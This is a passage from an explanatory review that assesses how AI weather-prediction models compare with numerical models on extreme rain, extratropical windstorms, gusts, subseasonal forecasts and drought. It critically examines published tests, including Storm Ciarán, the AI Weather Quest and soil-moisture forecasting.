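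The largest reported advantage of AI models is in forecasting precipitation from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain and snow to coasts such as California's. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 24-hour totals, made up to ten days ahead, with satellite estimates. For rain above the local 95th percentile, the fractions skill score (FSS) one day ahead was about 0.61 for GraphCast and AIFS, against 0.22 to 0.24 for GFS and the mean of the American ensemble. The AI models kept a clear lead through day ten.

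The lead of GraphCast and AIFS over GFS may be too large to be true. The correlation between GFS's rain and the satellite estimate was below about 0.13 even one day ahead, which is very low for an operational model, while the correlations for GraphCast and AIFS were above 0.70. An error in matching the GFS data to the observations would produce such a gap, although Vicens-Miquel and colleagues do not report one. The AI models' errors are more informative than this comparison. At short lead times they forecast too much rain in the places with heavy falls, and by day ten too little.

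Results for AI ensembles are positive but modest. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that, when checked against weather stations, the AIFS ensemble forecast 24-hour rain better than the IFS ensemble in roughly the first week, or first half, of the forecast. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for Africa from GraphCast, GenCast and Google's FGN with those from the IFS ensemble, one to nine days ahead. They corrected all the forecasts in the same way and checked them against three datasets that combine satellite and gauge measurements.

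The AI models' continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) was typically about 5% lower than that of the IFS ensemble. From June to September, the gain was over 15% around Cameroon and Gabon one day ahead, but it shrank to 2–5% at longer lead times. The AI models did better in wet regions, while the numerical model did better in dry, high areas, probably because its finer grid represents mountains better. After correction, GraphCast's single forecasts were about as good as FGN's ensemble at short lead times, but FGN was better at longer ones.

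These ensemble scores cover all amounts of rain, and light rain dominates them, so they don't show whether an AI ensemble gives better warning of 100 mm of rain in a day.

### Driving a regional model with an AI forecast

A regional numerical model such as WRF covers a limited area on a fine grid. It needs a starting state for that area and data on the weather entering at its edges throughout the forecast. A global numerical model normally supplies both. Researchers can use an AI model's forecast instead and calculate the rainfall with the regional model. This works even with an AI model that doesn't forecast rain, such as Pangu-Weather.

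Wang (2026), in *Improving forecasts of extreme rainfall induced by landfalling typhoon Bebinca (2024)*, studied the strongest typhoon to hit Shanghai since 1949. Wang ran WRF 20 times, varying the starting time and whether FuXi, Pangu-Weather, FengWu or GFS supplied the surrounding weather. FuXi and Pangu-Weather improved the forecasts of the track and the extreme rain, particularly at longer lead times. Among the runs driven by AI models, those using FengWu had the smallest track errors and did best within 72 hours.

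Much of the benefit probably comes from better track forecasts, because the heaviest rain moves with the storm. Wang also found stronger contrasts between air masses and better organised thunderstorms in the AI-driven runs, which both affect where and how hard it rains.

All 20 runs forecast the same typhoon, and the conference abstract gives no rainfall scores. The baseline was GFS, so the test doesn't show whether AI models would also be a better source of the surrounding weather than ECMWF's numerical forecasts. The test of this method on the 2023 North China floods has the same limit, because its baseline was also an American global forecast.

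The method does not reduce the computing needed to run the regional model. It cannot correct a large error in the AI model's forecast, such as a typhoon heading for the wrong province. The regional model also needs several hours to develop its own storms from a smooth starting state, so the method is of little use for forecasting the next hour or two.

### Learning from radar, satellites and gauges

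AI models can also learn to predict rain from observations instead of ERA5. WeatherNext 3 learned from satellite estimates, but its lead over the IFS ensemble was much smaller when forecasts were checked against rain gauges. Its developers tested its probability forecasts only for light rain.

A finer grid helps with larger rainfall amounts. *A regional high resolution AI weather model* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for the western United States with a 6 km grid over the region. According to Breeze in Busan, the model was trained on more detailed regional data and represented heavy rain more realistically than a coarser global AI model. In atmospheric rivers it was competitive with a specialised version of the WRF weather model, but it underestimated some of the largest totals.

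Another approach is to correct a global AI forecast with recent measurements. *Bridging Global AI Models and Local Extremes* (Chen, 2026) does this for GraphCast with a network called SynQPF-Net. For forecasts six hours ahead, the network doubled the critical success index for rain of 10 mm or more. It mainly extended the recent pattern of observed rain for the first 12 hours, then gave more weight to GraphCast's wind and moisture forecasts. A doubled score can still be low, and 10 mm is far below the amount that causes most floods.

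Forecasts for the next few hours, which meteorologists call nowcasts, rely even more on observations. The simplest method tracks the rain on successive radar images and assumes it will keep moving at the same speed. This works for perhaps an hour, but it cannot predict whether a storm will grow, split or die out. A neural network trained on many past sequences of images can learn some of these changes. It can also run without waiting several hours for a global analysis, by which time a thunderstorm may be over.

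Researchers led by Youngjun Hong at Seoul National University have built a nowcasting model that uses only radar images and aims to predict extreme as well as ordinary rain, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accurate Forecasting of Heavy Downpours Using Only Radar Images* (2026). Satellite images can also be used for nowcasting where there is no radar. In October 2026 China's National Satellite Meteorological Center presented a model that takes two hours of images from the Fengyun-4 satellite and predicts how the clouds will develop. Han Bowei, an engineer there, said it can forecast severe thunderstorms four hours ahead, according to China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026). Han gave no figures for hits or false alarms, and clouds seen from above are only an indirect sign of how much rain reaches the ground.

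### Which claims hold

AI models forecast the broad pattern of rain better than global numerical models at lead times from about one day to at least a week. They did better in tests in the United States, in Africa and during atmospheric rivers, although the margin varied widely. This advantage applies to light and moderate rain, and probably to rainfall above the local 95th percentile.

For the heaviest 1% of six-hour rainfall totals, how well AI models perform relative to other models depends on the lead time and the model they are compared with. A numerical model with a 3 km grid was better than GraphCast in the first hours, but neither had a clear advantage by the second day. Single forecasts from global AI models usually underestimate peaks above 100 mm in a day. *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models* (Shin, Choi and Park, 2026) also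 found that AI models tend to underestimate heavy summer rain, and recommended correcting the forecasts before using them.

Most of these results predate May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded both AIFS and its numerical model, so newer comparisons could favour either side.

Zhang Fanghua, a chief forecaster at China's National Meteorological Center, made a stronger claim in October 2026. Zhang said that AI trained on decades of extreme rain and on forecasters' experience can now predict extreme downpours, such as 50 mm in one hour, three days ahead (Zhang Jiaxing, *巧用AI“追风测雨”*, 2026). A model may well be able to predict three days ahead that such downpours are likely somewhere in a province, because that depends mostly on large-scale winds and moisture. Predicting which town will get 50 mm in which hour is far harder, and Zhang Fanghua gave no scores to show that any model can do it.

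## Windstorms outside the tropics

Extratropical cyclones are the winter storms that cross the middle latitudes. They are larger than typhoons and form along fronts, where the contrast between warm and cold air supplies their energy. According to *Forecast biases of extratropical cyclones classified by their diabatic heating intensity* (Yu, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), heat from condensing water is a second energy source and often drives the rapid deepening of a storm that has already formed.

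A 0.25-degree grid represents an extratropical windstorm well as a whole, but the worst damage comes from narrow bands of wind inside it. One of these, the cold conveyor belt, is a low-level current that curls around the storm's centre on its cold side. Another is the sting jet, which descends from the tip of the storm's hooked cloud over a few hours and strikes an area perhaps 50 to 100 km across. Only two to four grid points fit across such an area from north to south. Gusts, which last a few seconds, are far too small for the grid to resolve.

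### Storm Ciarán, November 2023

Storm Ciarán was the first windstorm for which researchers compared several AI models in detail. It struck north-western France, the Channel Islands and southern England on 2 November 2023, after its central pressure fell 34 hPa in 24 hours. A gust reached 57.5 metres per second (207 km/h) at Pointe du Raz in Brittany. The storm killed at least 16 people and cut off power to about 1.2 million French households.

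Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024) tested FourCastNet, FourCastNet v2, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* These are early single-forecast models, so the results reflect what the first generation could do. All four started from the same ECMWF analysis and were trained on data from before 2023.

Two days ahead, the AI models forecast the storm's track about as well as the numerical models. They forecast a central pressure of 951 to 955 hPa, against 954 in the analysis, and correctly placed the storm beneath the high-altitude jet stream that made it deepen. But the winds they forecast were much too weak. The table gives the strongest wind 10 metres above the ground at the storm's peak, from forecasts made 48 hours earlier.

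| Source | Grid spacing | Peak wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 9 km | 34 |
| ERA5 | 31 km | 30 |
| HRES | 9 km | 36 |
| Five other numerical forecasts | 9 to 31 km | 30 to 40 |
| Four AI models | 28 km | 25 to 26 |

A forecast can have the right central pressure and the wrong wind because wind depends on how steeply the pressure changes from place to place. Away from the ground, and where the air moves in a nearly straight line, the wind speed is roughly

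V = (1 / ρf) × Δp / Δn

Outside the tropics, the wind speed well above the ground is approximately Δp/(ρfΔn), where ρ is the density of the air, f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation, and Δp is the pressure difference over a distance Δn. At the latitude of the English Channel, a difference of 5 hPa over 100 km gives a wind of about 37 metres per second. If a model smooths that difference to 4 hPa, a change of only 1 hPa, the wind drops to about 30 metres per second.

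Charlton-Perez and colleagues think this kind of smoothing probably made the forecast winds for Ciarán too weak. The AI models also blurred the sharp front that wrapped around the storm's centre, and the strongest winds blew near that front. Even in forecasts started 24 hours before the peak, the winds about a kilometre up were 4 to 8 metres per second too weak.

### From one storm to a whole winter

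*Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES on strong winds of every kind in 2020. All three models started from the HRES analysis, and ERA5 was the reference. For the strongest 5% of winds worldwide, GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES at most lead times, while Pangu-Weather's error was about the same as that of HRES at first and larger at longer lead times. In the middle latitudes, the three models performed similarly. Both AI models slightly underestimated strong winds in every region, whereas HRES reproduced their distribution in ERA5 almost perfectly.

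Olivetti and Messori's comparison is a mild test of windstorm forecasts. It scored the models on a 1.5-degree grid, with points about 167 km apart from north to south, which is too coarse to show a sting jet. The strongest 5% of winds includes about 35 of the 702 forecast times at a typical point, so many of these winds did no damage. The operational version of GraphCast also had an advantage because its fine-tuning data included 2020, the test year.

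*Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche and colleagues, 2025) examines two heatwaves and the North American winter storm of February 2021, best known for the freeze in Texas. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES on the winter storm at several lead times, but this is weak evidence of how well they would forecast the peak winds of a storm like Ciarán.

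The most systematic test covers the winter of Storm Ciarán. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, ran seven AI models every day from October 2023 to March 2024. They tracked the storms in each ten-day forecast and matched them with the 1,008 cyclones in ECMWF's analysis. The AI forecasts included 63% to 71% of these cyclones, compared with 70% for ECMWF's numerical model, so missed storms probably did not distort the comparison much.

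Most of the AI models predicted the storms' positions as accurately as ECMWF's numerical model, and AIFS and FuXi were more accurate at four to eight days. FengWu, Aurora and FuXi moved storms too slowly from about day four. All seven AI models underestimated the strongest wind within 6 degrees of a storm's centre. The typical error was 2 to 3 metres per second six hours into the forecast, and by day ten it had reached 4 to 5 metres per second in the better models and about 10 in FengWu and Aurora. FuXi's error doubled at day five, when it switches from one version of its network to the next. ECMWF's numerical model had no consistent bias, though the analysis used as the reference comes from the same model.

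Small errors in forecast wind speed matter because damage rises steeply with speed. Dacre and colleagues estimate that forecasting a 25 m/s wind 1 to 1.5 m/s too low understates the damage by 12% to 19%, if damage grows with the cube of wind speed. The usual insurance formula cubes only the excess over a local threshold, which makes the effect larger. With a threshold of 20 m/s, a forecast of 23.5 m/s instead of 25 m/s gives (3.5 / 5)³ = 0.34 of the true loss, an underestimate of about two thirds.

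*Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models* (Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on six damaging British storms from the same winter. The models generally predicted strong winds from a storm's broad conveyor belts well, but underestimated those from sting jets and the narrower cold conveyor belt. No model was best or worst across the storms. Storm Henk was hard to forecast for both AI and numerical models, and the UK Met Office issued late and inaccurate warnings for it. The AI models did worst on Storm Isha, which the numerical models had predicted well.

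The better model for a particular user also depends on what protection costs. Someone who can prepare cheaply should act on a small chance of damage and so needs a model that misses few storms, while someone whose precautions are expensive needs one that gives few false alarms. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* found that, for extreme temperature and wind, HRES was more valuable when protection was cheap relative to the loss, and AIFS was more valuable when protection was expensive.

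### Why the winds are too weak

The coarse grid, the weak winds in ERA5 and training on squared error could each weaken a forecast storm. For Ciarán, ERA5's peak wind was 4 metres per second below the analysis, and a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have been too low by the same amount. The AI models were another 4 to 5 metres per second below ERA5, so roughly half of their total error came from the models themselves.

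Grid size cannot explain that second half. Four of the numerical forecasts came from models with grids of 20 to 31 km, similar to the AI models' grid, and none had a peak wind below 30. Charlton-Perez and colleagues conclude that neither the grid nor the ERA5 training data explains the weak winds. Their evidence supports this for the gap between the AI models and ERA5, but ERA5's coarse grid could still have caused the gap between ERA5 and the analysis.

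In the whole-winter test, the AI models' wind errors shrank by 1.5 to 3 metres per second when Dacre and colleagues used ERA5 instead of the analysis as the reference. Even the better models still forecast peak winds 1 to 1.5 metres per second too low. The errors in central pressure did not change, so the difference between the two datasets matters mainly for wind.

Squared-error training blurs forecasts, which best explains why the predicted winds weaken further with lead time. Blurring is a less obvious explanation for errors six hours ahead, when little is uncertain. Rollout training may contribute to these early errors, because the smoothing it encourages in later steps can carry over to earlier ones.

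Yu and colleagues found another possible cause near the ground. They compared 12-hour forecasts from AIFS and ECMWF's numerical model for winter storms over the North Atlantic, North Pacific and Southern Ocean in 2023 and 2024. AIFS had a smaller bias in pressure but a larger one in wind. Both models reproduced the part of the wind that follows from pressure differences. AIFS underestimated the rest near the ground, where it depends largely on friction, but not higher up. Its developers had already fine-tuned AIFS on ECMWF's operational analyses, so ERA5's weak winds cannot be the whole explanation.

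This differs from the explanation for Ciarán, where the pressure field itself seemed too smooth. Both explanations could be right, because Yu and colleagues averaged the wind within 750 km of each storm's centre, which hides any smoothing of a band 50 km wide.

### Ensembles, finer grids and hybrid models

*Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026), an ECMWF study, compares two AI models that use the same coarse grid but different training. It covers Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland in January 2025, and Storm Amy, which hit Scotland that October. One model was the single-forecast AIFS, trained on squared error, and the other was one member of the AIFS ensemble, trained on a form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For Amy, the ensemble member had stronger peak winds, about 27 metres per second, partly because it placed the storm better.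 Both forecasts were still too weak for both storms. As Éowyn crossed Ireland, their winds about 1.5 km up weakened near the centre, although their central pressure was only about 4 hPa too high.

Karmouche and colleagues conclude that training for probabilities helps but cannot fully make up for a grid of about 32 km. Two storms and one ensemble member are weak evidence for the size of the improvement. The station readings were also incomplete, because the wind knocked out a station on the Scottish island of Tiree during Amy and another in Ireland during Éowyn. The true peaks were probably higher than recorded, and the forecast errors larger.

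Long simulations also suggest that an AI model can keep its storms strong on a 0.25-degree grid. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) ran several models freely for up to 18 months and compared their North Atlantic and European storms with those in ERA5. With corrections added to keep it stable, FourCastNet 3, which trains on the CRPS, matched the number and strength of ERA5's storms. AIFS, Aurora and a model of the FourCastNet v2 type produced fewer storms with weaker winds. The runs simulate typical storms rather than forecast particular ones, and the models differ in more than their training.

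In its developers' global test, GenCast predicted high winds better than the IFS ensemble, as measured by the Brier score. But the test covered high winds of all kinds, not just those from windstorms outside the tropics, and *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* notes that there are few independent tests of AI ensembles on extremes.

Finer grids have given mixed results. Hewitt and colleagues found that a version of Aurora with a 0.1-degree grid forecast the British storms' peak winds no better than coarser models, even though small features produced the strongest winds in four of the six storms. Bris, an AI model with a much finer grid over the Nordic region than elsewhere, forecast strong winds in Norway better than ECMWF's numerical model. However, MEPS, the regional numerical model used there, was better than Bris for the strongest winds.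 Bris also missed the strongest winds near the centre of Storm Poly.

An AI model can also steer a numerical one. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a version of ECMWF's model that repeatedly pulls its largest weather patterns towards the AIFS forecast. The physical equations still calculate smaller features, such as fronts and wind bands. In a forecast of Amy made nearly five days ahead, AIFS underestimated the peak winds over western Scotland, but the ordinary numerical model and the hybrid did not. The hybrid keeps the AI model's advantage in placing storms, but it needs as much computing as the numerical model.

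### Gusts

Trees and roofs often fail in gusts, but many AI models forecast only the wind averaged over a longer period. AIFS had no gust forecast when Karmouche and colleagues tested it. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power cuts, found no gusts in any of the AI forecasts in the American archive it used. Its researchers estimated them from the winds at 10 and 100 metres:

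g = w₁₀ + 0.5 × (w₁₀₀ − w₁₀)

If the wind is 20 metres per second at a height of 10 metres and 30 at 100 metres, the formula estimates a gust of 25. When wind increases with height, the formula cannot give a gust stronger than the wind at 100 metres. Real gusts can be much stronger, because turbulence brings fast air down from higher up. Ciarán's strongest recorded gust, 57.5 metres per second, exceeded the winds of 48 to 50 metres per second in HRES and ERA5 about a kilometre above the ground.

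Training on measured gusts is more promising. In one study of storms in the north-eastern United States, a neural network that corrected the regional numerical model WRF reduced the error in its gust forecasts by 47%, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (2025) proposes a similar correction for AI models and thunderstorms. A global AI model can forecast the conditions in which thunderstorms form, and a statistical method can then estimate the range of gusts across a region, but not which village will get the strongest.

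## Drought and forecasts weeks ahead

A ten-day forecast can cover the whole life of a storm but only a small part of a drought, which builds up over weeks, months or years as too little water arrives. Suppose a farming district usually gets 300 mm of rain from March to May, but has had only 150 mm with ten days left. Those ten days would normally bring about 33 mm. Making up the shortage would take 150 mm, about four and a half times as much, so even a perfect forecast of those ten days would help the farmers little, because they needed a warning in February, before they sowed.

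### What counts as a drought

Meteorologists classify droughts by where the water is missing. Edris, McGovern and Hickey (2026), in *Prediction of Drought and Flash Drought in Africa at the Seasonal-to-Subseasonal Scale*, describe meteorological drought as a shortage of rain, agricultural drought as a shortage of soil moisture, and hydrological drought as a shortage of groundwater, which can last for years. A shortage of rain doesn't always dry the soil enough to harm crops, and hot, windy weather can dry the soil even when rainfall is only slightly below normal.

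In a flash drought, the soil dries out within about two to six weeks. Researchers have no agreed definition, but a common one requires soil moisture to fall from above the 40th percentile for that place and time of year to below the 20th, losing at least five percentile points every five days on average.

For shortages of rain, the usual measure is the standardised precipitation index, or SPI:

SPI = Φ⁻¹( H(x) )

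Here x is the rainfall over a chosen period, such as March to May, and H(x) is the share of past periods at the same time of year that were as dry or drier. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a position on the standard bell curve. If 4 of the past 60 springs were as dry or drier, H(x) is 0.067 and the SPI is –1.5, meaning the spring was drier than about 93% of past ones. An SPI of 0 is the median, and –2 is drier than about 98% of past periods. Statisticians usually fit a smooth curve to the past totals instead of counting them, so the index can also describe a season drier than any on record.

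The SPI depends on the length of the period it covers. After a wet month in a dry year, the one-month SPI may be positive while the twelve-month SPI is still –1.5. The index also doesn't include evaporation, so it can miss a flash drought caused by heat.

### What remains predictable after two weeks

By the third week, the starting state of the atmosphere has lost most of its influence on the forecast, but some slower processes still make certain kinds of weather more likely. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and lasts for months, shifts rainfall across the tropics and beyond. The Madden–Julian oscillation is a vast area of cloud and rain that moves eastward around the tropics, usually in 30 to 60 days. Soil moisture also changes slowly, so a dry spell can leave the soil dry for weeks or months.

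These influences are weak in most places and at most times, so the baseline is hard to beat. That baseline is climatology, the forecast that simply repeats the long-term average for the time of year, or the long-term spread of outcomes if the forecast is a probability. If r is a forecast's anomaly correlation and σ is the typical size of the actual departures from normal, the lowest RMSE that a forecaster can reach by rescaling the forecast is

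σ √(1 − r²)

A forecast that always gives the climatological average has a root-mean-square error of σ, the standard deviation of the observations. A forecast whose correlation with the observations is 0.3 can lower that error by at most 5%, to 0.95σ. Forecasters therefore average the weather over whole weeks, which removes some unpredictable variation, and give probabilities instead of a single value.

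### Training a model to look six weeks ahead

An ordinary AI weather model can run for six weeks, but its small errors build up and its simulated climate may drift. FuXi-S2S, a relative of the FuXi model, forecasts daily averages up to 42 days ahead instead of the weather every six hours. Its developers trained it on ERA5 data from 1950 to 2016, including sea surface temperature and the heat radiation escaping to space, which shows where tropical storm clouds are. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), the model creates its ensemble by varying its internal representation of the weather, and it learns from past data how large the variations should be in each situation.

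ECMWF's sub-seasonal AIFS takes one step per day, so a six-week forecast needs 42 steps instead of the 168 that six-hour steps would require. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026) built it from the AIFS ensemble model and added higher levels of the atmosphere, because sudden warmings in the stratosphere can affect winter weather for weeks. They trained the network first on one-day forecasts and then on three-day rollouts. Longer rollouts did not improve its scores, so they stopped at three days, although the model forecasts six weeks ahead.

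The researchers remove the remaining drift after the forecast by running the model for the same time of year in each of the past 20 years and comparing the new forecast with those runs. If the model is always 1 °C too warm in week four, its past forecasts are too warm by the same amount, and the error cancels out.

Neither FuXi-S2S nor the sub-seasonal AIFS forecasts soil moisture, one of the slow influences that matter most for drought. Schloer and colleagues plan to connect their model to land and ocean components.

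### Tests of rain and temperature weeks ahead

The developers of FuXi-S2S compared its forecasts for 2017 to 2021 with those of ECMWF's sub-seasonal numerical ensemble. FuXi-S2S gave useful forecasts of the Madden–Julian oscillation up to 36 days ahead, compared with 30 for ECMWF's model, and it forecast rain better. The two models' average forecasts of temperature were about equally good. From week three onwards, both models' forecasts had a correlation below 0.5 with the actual weather, and their rain forecasts beat climatology mainly in the tropics.

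FuXi-S2S had 51 members in this test and ECMWF's ensemble had 11. Suppose that an event has a long-term chance p, and that an ensemble of M members contains no information beyond climatology. Its forecast probability will scatter around p by chance, so its average Brier score is

p (1 − p) (1 + 1/M)

For an event with probability p, climatology has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). An ensemble drawn at random from climatology would score 9% worse than this with 11 members but only 2% worse with 51, although both contain the same information. Unless the scoring corrects for ensemble size, this could account for some of FuXi-S2S's lead in probability scores. *Skillful Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting of Extreme Events with a Multi-Sphere Coupled Probabilistic Model* (2025) also compares 51 members from a later model, TianXing-S2S, with 11 from ECMWF.

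Schloer and colleagues compared the sub-seasonal AIFS with ECMWF's numerical model on 2007 to 2011, years they had left out of training, using ten ensemble members for each. In weeks two to six, AIFS was about as good overall and had smaller systematic errors. It forecast the cloud and rain part of the Madden–Julian oscillation usefully for 33 days, against 25 for the numerical model, but this gain is uncertain because five years contain few independent episodes. For the full oscillation, including winds, the difference in probability scores was not significant after day 12.

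Skill falls further in weeks five and six. *FengWu-W2S* (2024) reports that this model's probability forecasts of temperature over land were generally worse than climatology by then.

### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF has run a live competition for forecasts of this kind, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. Each week, teams forecast the average temperature, air pressure and total rain for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For every place they divide past weeks into five equal groups, from the lowest fifth to the highest, and give a probability for each group. The ranked probability score compares the cumulative probabilities F with the outcome O:

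RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², summed over the five groups

Oₖ is 1 if the result fell in group k or a lower one, and 0 otherwise. Climatology gives each group a probability of 20%. If the week turns out to be in the driest fifth, climatology scores 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 1.20. A team that gave probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, from driest to wettest, scores about 0.77, which is 36% better. If the week falls in the wettest fifth instead, the team scores about 1.77, which is 47% worse than climatology. A team that leans towards dry weather therefore beats climatology overall only if it is right often enough.

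*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat climatology at both lead times on the average of the three variables from September to November 2025, and seven did so in the following three months. These counts include only the best model from each of the ten leading teams. MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft researchers, came first in both periods and was significantly better than ECMWF's numerical model on every variable. It uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's numerical ensemble, so it is not a purely AI forecast.

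The correction in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) has one part that learns the numerical model's usual errors for each place and date, and another that blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology. In the first period, the rain forecasts of all six numerical centres in the comparison were worse than climatology, while MicroDuet's were 6% to 7% better. In a separate test on 2017 to 2021, ECMWF's rain forecasts corrected this way were better than FuXi-S2S's at 97% to 99% of grid points.

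Schloer and colleagues entered the best purely AI model of the first six months, a version of the sub-seasonal AIFS trained only on ERA5. It clearly beat ECMWF's numerical model only on rain. Over 29 weeks, its average score was about the same as the numerical model's and significantly better than that of FuXi-S2S, which the China Meteorological Administration entered as Fengshun. The numerical model was best on temperature, and FuXi-S2S scored highest on rain. ECMWF scores all entries against preliminary ERA5 data, so weaknesses in ERA5's rainfall data also affect the rain results.

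More models have beaten climatology since then, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the rise to new entrants, while the number of established models with positive scores stayed fairly stable. Scores were also high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, when the tropical Pacific provides a stronger signal. In its second year, the competition will add the Madden–Julian oscillation and the number of tropical storm days, but not soil moisture or drought.

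### The start of the Indian monsoon

Many Indian farmers sow when the monsoon arrives. If they sow after an early shower and several dry weeks follow, the seedlings may die, so a forecast of when continuous rain will begin can be more useful than a forecast of the season's total rainfall. Most public forecasts have covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of the country.

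*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports a test of how well six global AI models forecast the local start date of the monsoon across India. Some forecasts were skilful weeks ahead, although most of the models had learned rain from ERA5 and none had trained for this task. India's agriculture ministry led a project that blended two AI models into probability forecasts and sent them to 38 million farmers in 2025. One year provides only one monsoon start in each place, too few to check whether the probabilities were right. The developers could draw on 125 years of Indian rain gauge data, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), and these data are a much better record of past start dates than ERA5.

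Rains can start on time and then fail, so predicting a drought requires a forecast for the whole season, not just the start date. AI models have had fewer tests at this range. Researchers led by the UK Met Office tested ACE2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on three-month forecasts. Its skill was comparable to, but lower than, that of existing numerical systems, according to ForecastWatch's *Machine Learning Seasonal Forecasting Capability*. It needed far less computing.

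### Direct tests on dry soil

Few researchers have tested AI forecasts on drought itself. The hazard test by Guan and colleagues, for example, covered floods. Claims that global AI models will improve drought warnings rest mainly on the models' scores for rain, temperature and the Madden–Julian oscillation. The direct tests on drought use specialised models and cover short periods.

The most informative study is *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting* (Otero, Özer and colleagues, 2026). Its model, SMCast, uses 90 days of European weather and soil data to forecast five-day averages of moisture in the top metre of soil for the next 50 days. SMCast predicts the change from the latest value. A version trained to predict moisture directly did worse than persistence, the forecast that soil moisture will not change.

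The tests of SMCast covered 2021 and 2022, a period that included a severe European drought. The table gives the average error over the first 45 days, in cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.036 |
| Persistence | 0.017 |
| ECMWF's numerical ensemble, uncorrected | 0.084 |
| ECMWF's numerical ensemble, corrected | 0.020 |
| SMCast | 0.013 |

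SMCast's error was 63% smaller than climatology's, but persistence's error was already 52% smaller. Most of SMCast's skill therefore comes from how slowly soil moisture changes, and its 22% lower error than persistence is a fairer measure of the model. The comparison with ECMWF's model is less even, because SMCast starts from ERA5 soil moisture and is also scored against it. ERA5's soil moisture is itself partly a model product, and Otero and colleagues did not check the forecasts against measurements in the ground.

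They then tested whether the models could identify soil drier than the 20th percentile, and whether the models could predict the onset of a flash drought. The table gives the models' threat scores.

| Event | Days ahead | SMCast | ECMWF, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 1–5 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Dry soil | 41–45 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flash drought onset | 21–25 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Flash drought onset | 41–45 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

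Picking a fifth of all cases at random would score about 0.11 for dry soil, so both models still have skill after six weeks. SMCast's lead is largest in the first five days, when the soil has hardly changed, which suggests that much of the lead comes from starting with the same dataset used to score the forecasts.

Scores for flash droughts are close to zero. About 81% of SMCast's onset warnings for days 41 to 45 were false alarms, which, combined with the threat score, implies that it detected only about 6% of onsets. The test included more than 300,000 cases but few separate droughts, because neighbouring places dry out together.

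### Drought in Africa

Edris and colleagues built DroughtFormer, a global model that forecasts soil moisture, evaporation and the condition of vegetation up to 90 days ahead, and tested it over Africa on 2020 and 2021. It was more accurate than climatology for moisture near the surface but not for rain, even over 30 days. In a forecast from mid-January 2021, it predicted, more than 60 days ahead, the dry soil that followed the failure of East Africa's spring rains, but it missed the shortage of rain and underestimated the drought's severity.

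Edris and colleagues had no access to the operational forecasts that African services use, so they compared DroughtFormer only with climatology and persistence. They also trained it on 2022 to 2024, when the same East African drought was still under way, so the test years were not fully independent. The model's correlations, above 0.85 for most variables, may also be inflated. The researchers appear to have measured departures from an overall average instead of the usual value for each date, which would give a model credit for reproducing the normal seasonal cycle.

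### Why flash droughts escape the forecasts

DroughtFormer usually predicted the direction of soil moisture changes correctly but underestimated their size, so it missed rapid drying. Other AI models have the same weakness. In tests that Otero and colleagues cite, a model for the United States had an F1 score of about 0.83 one day ahead and below 0.30 three weeks ahead. The F1 score also combines misses and false alarms, and these values correspond to threat scores of about 0.71 and below about 0.18. The studies define flash droughts differently, so these scores are not directly comparable with SMCast's.

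The averaging that weakens storms in single forecasts also hides flash droughts. If soil moisture is now at the 45th percentile and is equally likely to be at the 15th or still at the 45th in three weeks, a forecast of the average would be the 30th, which is above the 20th-percentile threshold for drought.

Probability forecasts can avoid this, and Otero and colleagues added a version of SMCast that gives a range of outcomes. Its probabilities of dry soil were reliable, but when ECMWF's corrected ensemble gave a 90% chance of dry soil, the soil was dry only about 63% of the time. However, SMCast gives a separate range for each five-day period, which does not show how likely the soil is to go from moist to dry within three weeks. To estimate that, a model would have to produce many complete sequences of soil moisture, as a weather ensemble does for storms, so that forecasters could count how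 many dry out in that time.
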